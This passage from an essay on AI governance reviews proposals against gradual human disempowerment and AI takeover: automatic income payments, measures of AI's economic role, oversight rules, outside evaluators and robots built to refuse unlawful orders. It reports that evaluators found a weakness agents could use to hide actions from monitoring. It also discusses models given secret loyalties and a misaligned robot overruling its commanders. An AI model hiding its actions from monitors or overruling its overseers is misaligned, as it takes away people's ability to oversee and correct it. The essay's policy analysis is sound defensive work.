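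A government could shorten the delay by passing the law now and having payments start automatically when labour's share of income falls below a set level. American states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment is high enough. In Korinek and Suh's example, with automation advancing by five percentage points a year, wages fall from their peak to their original level in about 22 months. The RAISE Act took as long to go from introduction to effect, so a law introduced at the peak on the same timetable would take effect only as the collapse was ending. An automatic payment could begin almost at once, though a future government could still repeal the law.

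Protecting independent judgement can start sooner. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their skills. Hospitals and courts could likewise have staff make some decisions without AI and compare the results. They should start before everyone relies on AI, while they can still measure how well people do without it.

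### Proposals for the slow routes

Kulveit and colleagues start with measurement. They would track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much AI spends unsupervised, and how much popular content people still create. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. None of these measures alone would show that people are losing control. A company may let AI choose its suppliers because that serves the owners well, and laws were already complicated before AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out how to tell helpful uses of AI from harmful ones, and at what level the loss of control becomes critical.

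Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on what AI may do. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to support human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that gives up a lot of growth may fall behind those that don't. Human oversight may also become a formality if, for example, a manager has to approve 5,000 AI decisions a day and complies with the law without reading any of them.

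Other proposals would make people more effective instead of holding AI back. These include faster democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. A delegate could help someone who could not otherwise follow a negotiation between AI systems. But if millions of people used delegates with the same slight bias, it would push them all in the same direction, so this proposal still requires some alignment work. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave governments more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

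Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that the usual safeguards depend on abilities that are disappearing. For example, a right to challenge an AI decision does little good once no official understands the decision well enough to judge the challenge. In his simulation, governments lose the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years without safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with standard ones. He counts the standard safeguards as a failure because governments still lose that ability. Yet ten or more extra years would be enough time for even a law as slow as the EU's, if someone used them. The simulation is highly simplified, so its dates are not very reliable.

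Sahoo would instead protect the ability to respond. He proposes budgets for long-term prevention that politicians can't divert during a crisis, and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI would decide faster. Both would take money and time. They could also protect bad priorities from a later government that wanted to change them, so a large majority would need some way to revise the rules.

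Andrew Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, including healthcare, farming and education. Companies in these industries profit from keeping people alive, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for laws that protect human life. Critch hopes they can gain enough from AI over about five years to keep up with the industries that serve machines, and he works in health technology for this reason. His plan doesn't depend on governments acting first, and a company that treats patients does some good even if the plan fails.

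However, the plan depends on the power that people would be losing. Hospitals can lobby because patients, insurers and governments pay them. Healthcare makes up about 18% of the American economy. If the economy grew tenfold while healthcare spending only doubled, that share would fall to 3.6%, and companies that served machines could outspend hospitals many times over. A small industry can still have political influence, as farming does, which receives large subsidies despite making up only about 1% of the American economy. But farmers gain influence from the US Senate, where thinly populated farming states have as many seats as populous ones, and that influence depends on elections that still matter. A strong healthcare industry might also keep people alive without giving them any say, since hospitals earn just as much from patients who have no power. Critch's plan is therefore more promising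 as a way to gain time while people still have money and votes than as a permanent defence.

### Measures that help against several routes, and measures that conflict

Outside evaluators are useful against both fast and slow routes. With enough access, the same team could look for signs that a model is planning a takeover, secretly serving one person or giving slanted political advice. In 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Evaluators can help people notice a problem sooner, but someone else still has to decide to act.

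Slower development also helps by delaying both automated AI research and the replacement of office workers. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. A smaller gap might make a takeover harder and leave people with more useful work. Such limits would be hard to enforce, since intelligence has no agreed unit and many copies of a limited system could still do a great deal together.

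Keeping enough people trained to run essential services without AI would help against almost every route. Soldiers and officials could refuse to join a coup, engineers could switch off a misaligned system without cutting the power to a city, and workers could still threaten to strike. The training takes years and looks wasteful while AI works well, so competition will tend to eliminate it unless governments fund or require it.

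Other measures lower one risk but raise another. Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance of losing control of an AI system. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If a government merged them into one project with the same 2% chance, that risk would fall to 2%. But whoever ran the project might use it to seize power. If merging the companies raised the chance of that from 1% to 10%, the total risk would still fall, from about 19% to 12%. If it raised the chance to 20%, the total risk would instead rise to about 22%.

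The power to block training raises the same problem on a smaller scale. An official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a political opponent's supplier and exempt a friendly one. Amodei wants a clearly defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is immature. Courts and independent evaluators could review the decisions, and the same rules could apply to the government's own models. Reviews take time, so a sensible law might let officials stop a training run at once but require a court to approve any long ban.

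Secrecy can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Anthropic has begun to train and run its most sensitive models on computers that few people can use. This makes the models harder to steal, but it also means fewer employees could notice if someone inside the company gave a model a secret loyalty. Holding a powerful model back from the public prevents some misuse but leaves its abilities with a small group. Giving outside evaluators access to these models would reduce both problems, although each additional person with access slightly raises the risk of theft.

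A military robot that refuses unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on a parliament, protects democracy, but a misaligned robot that overrules its commanders could be the start of a takeover. Designers could reduce this risk by building robots that can refuse to attack but never resist being switched off. Someone plotting a coup could then switch off the robots guarding the parliament, so it would still need some human guards.
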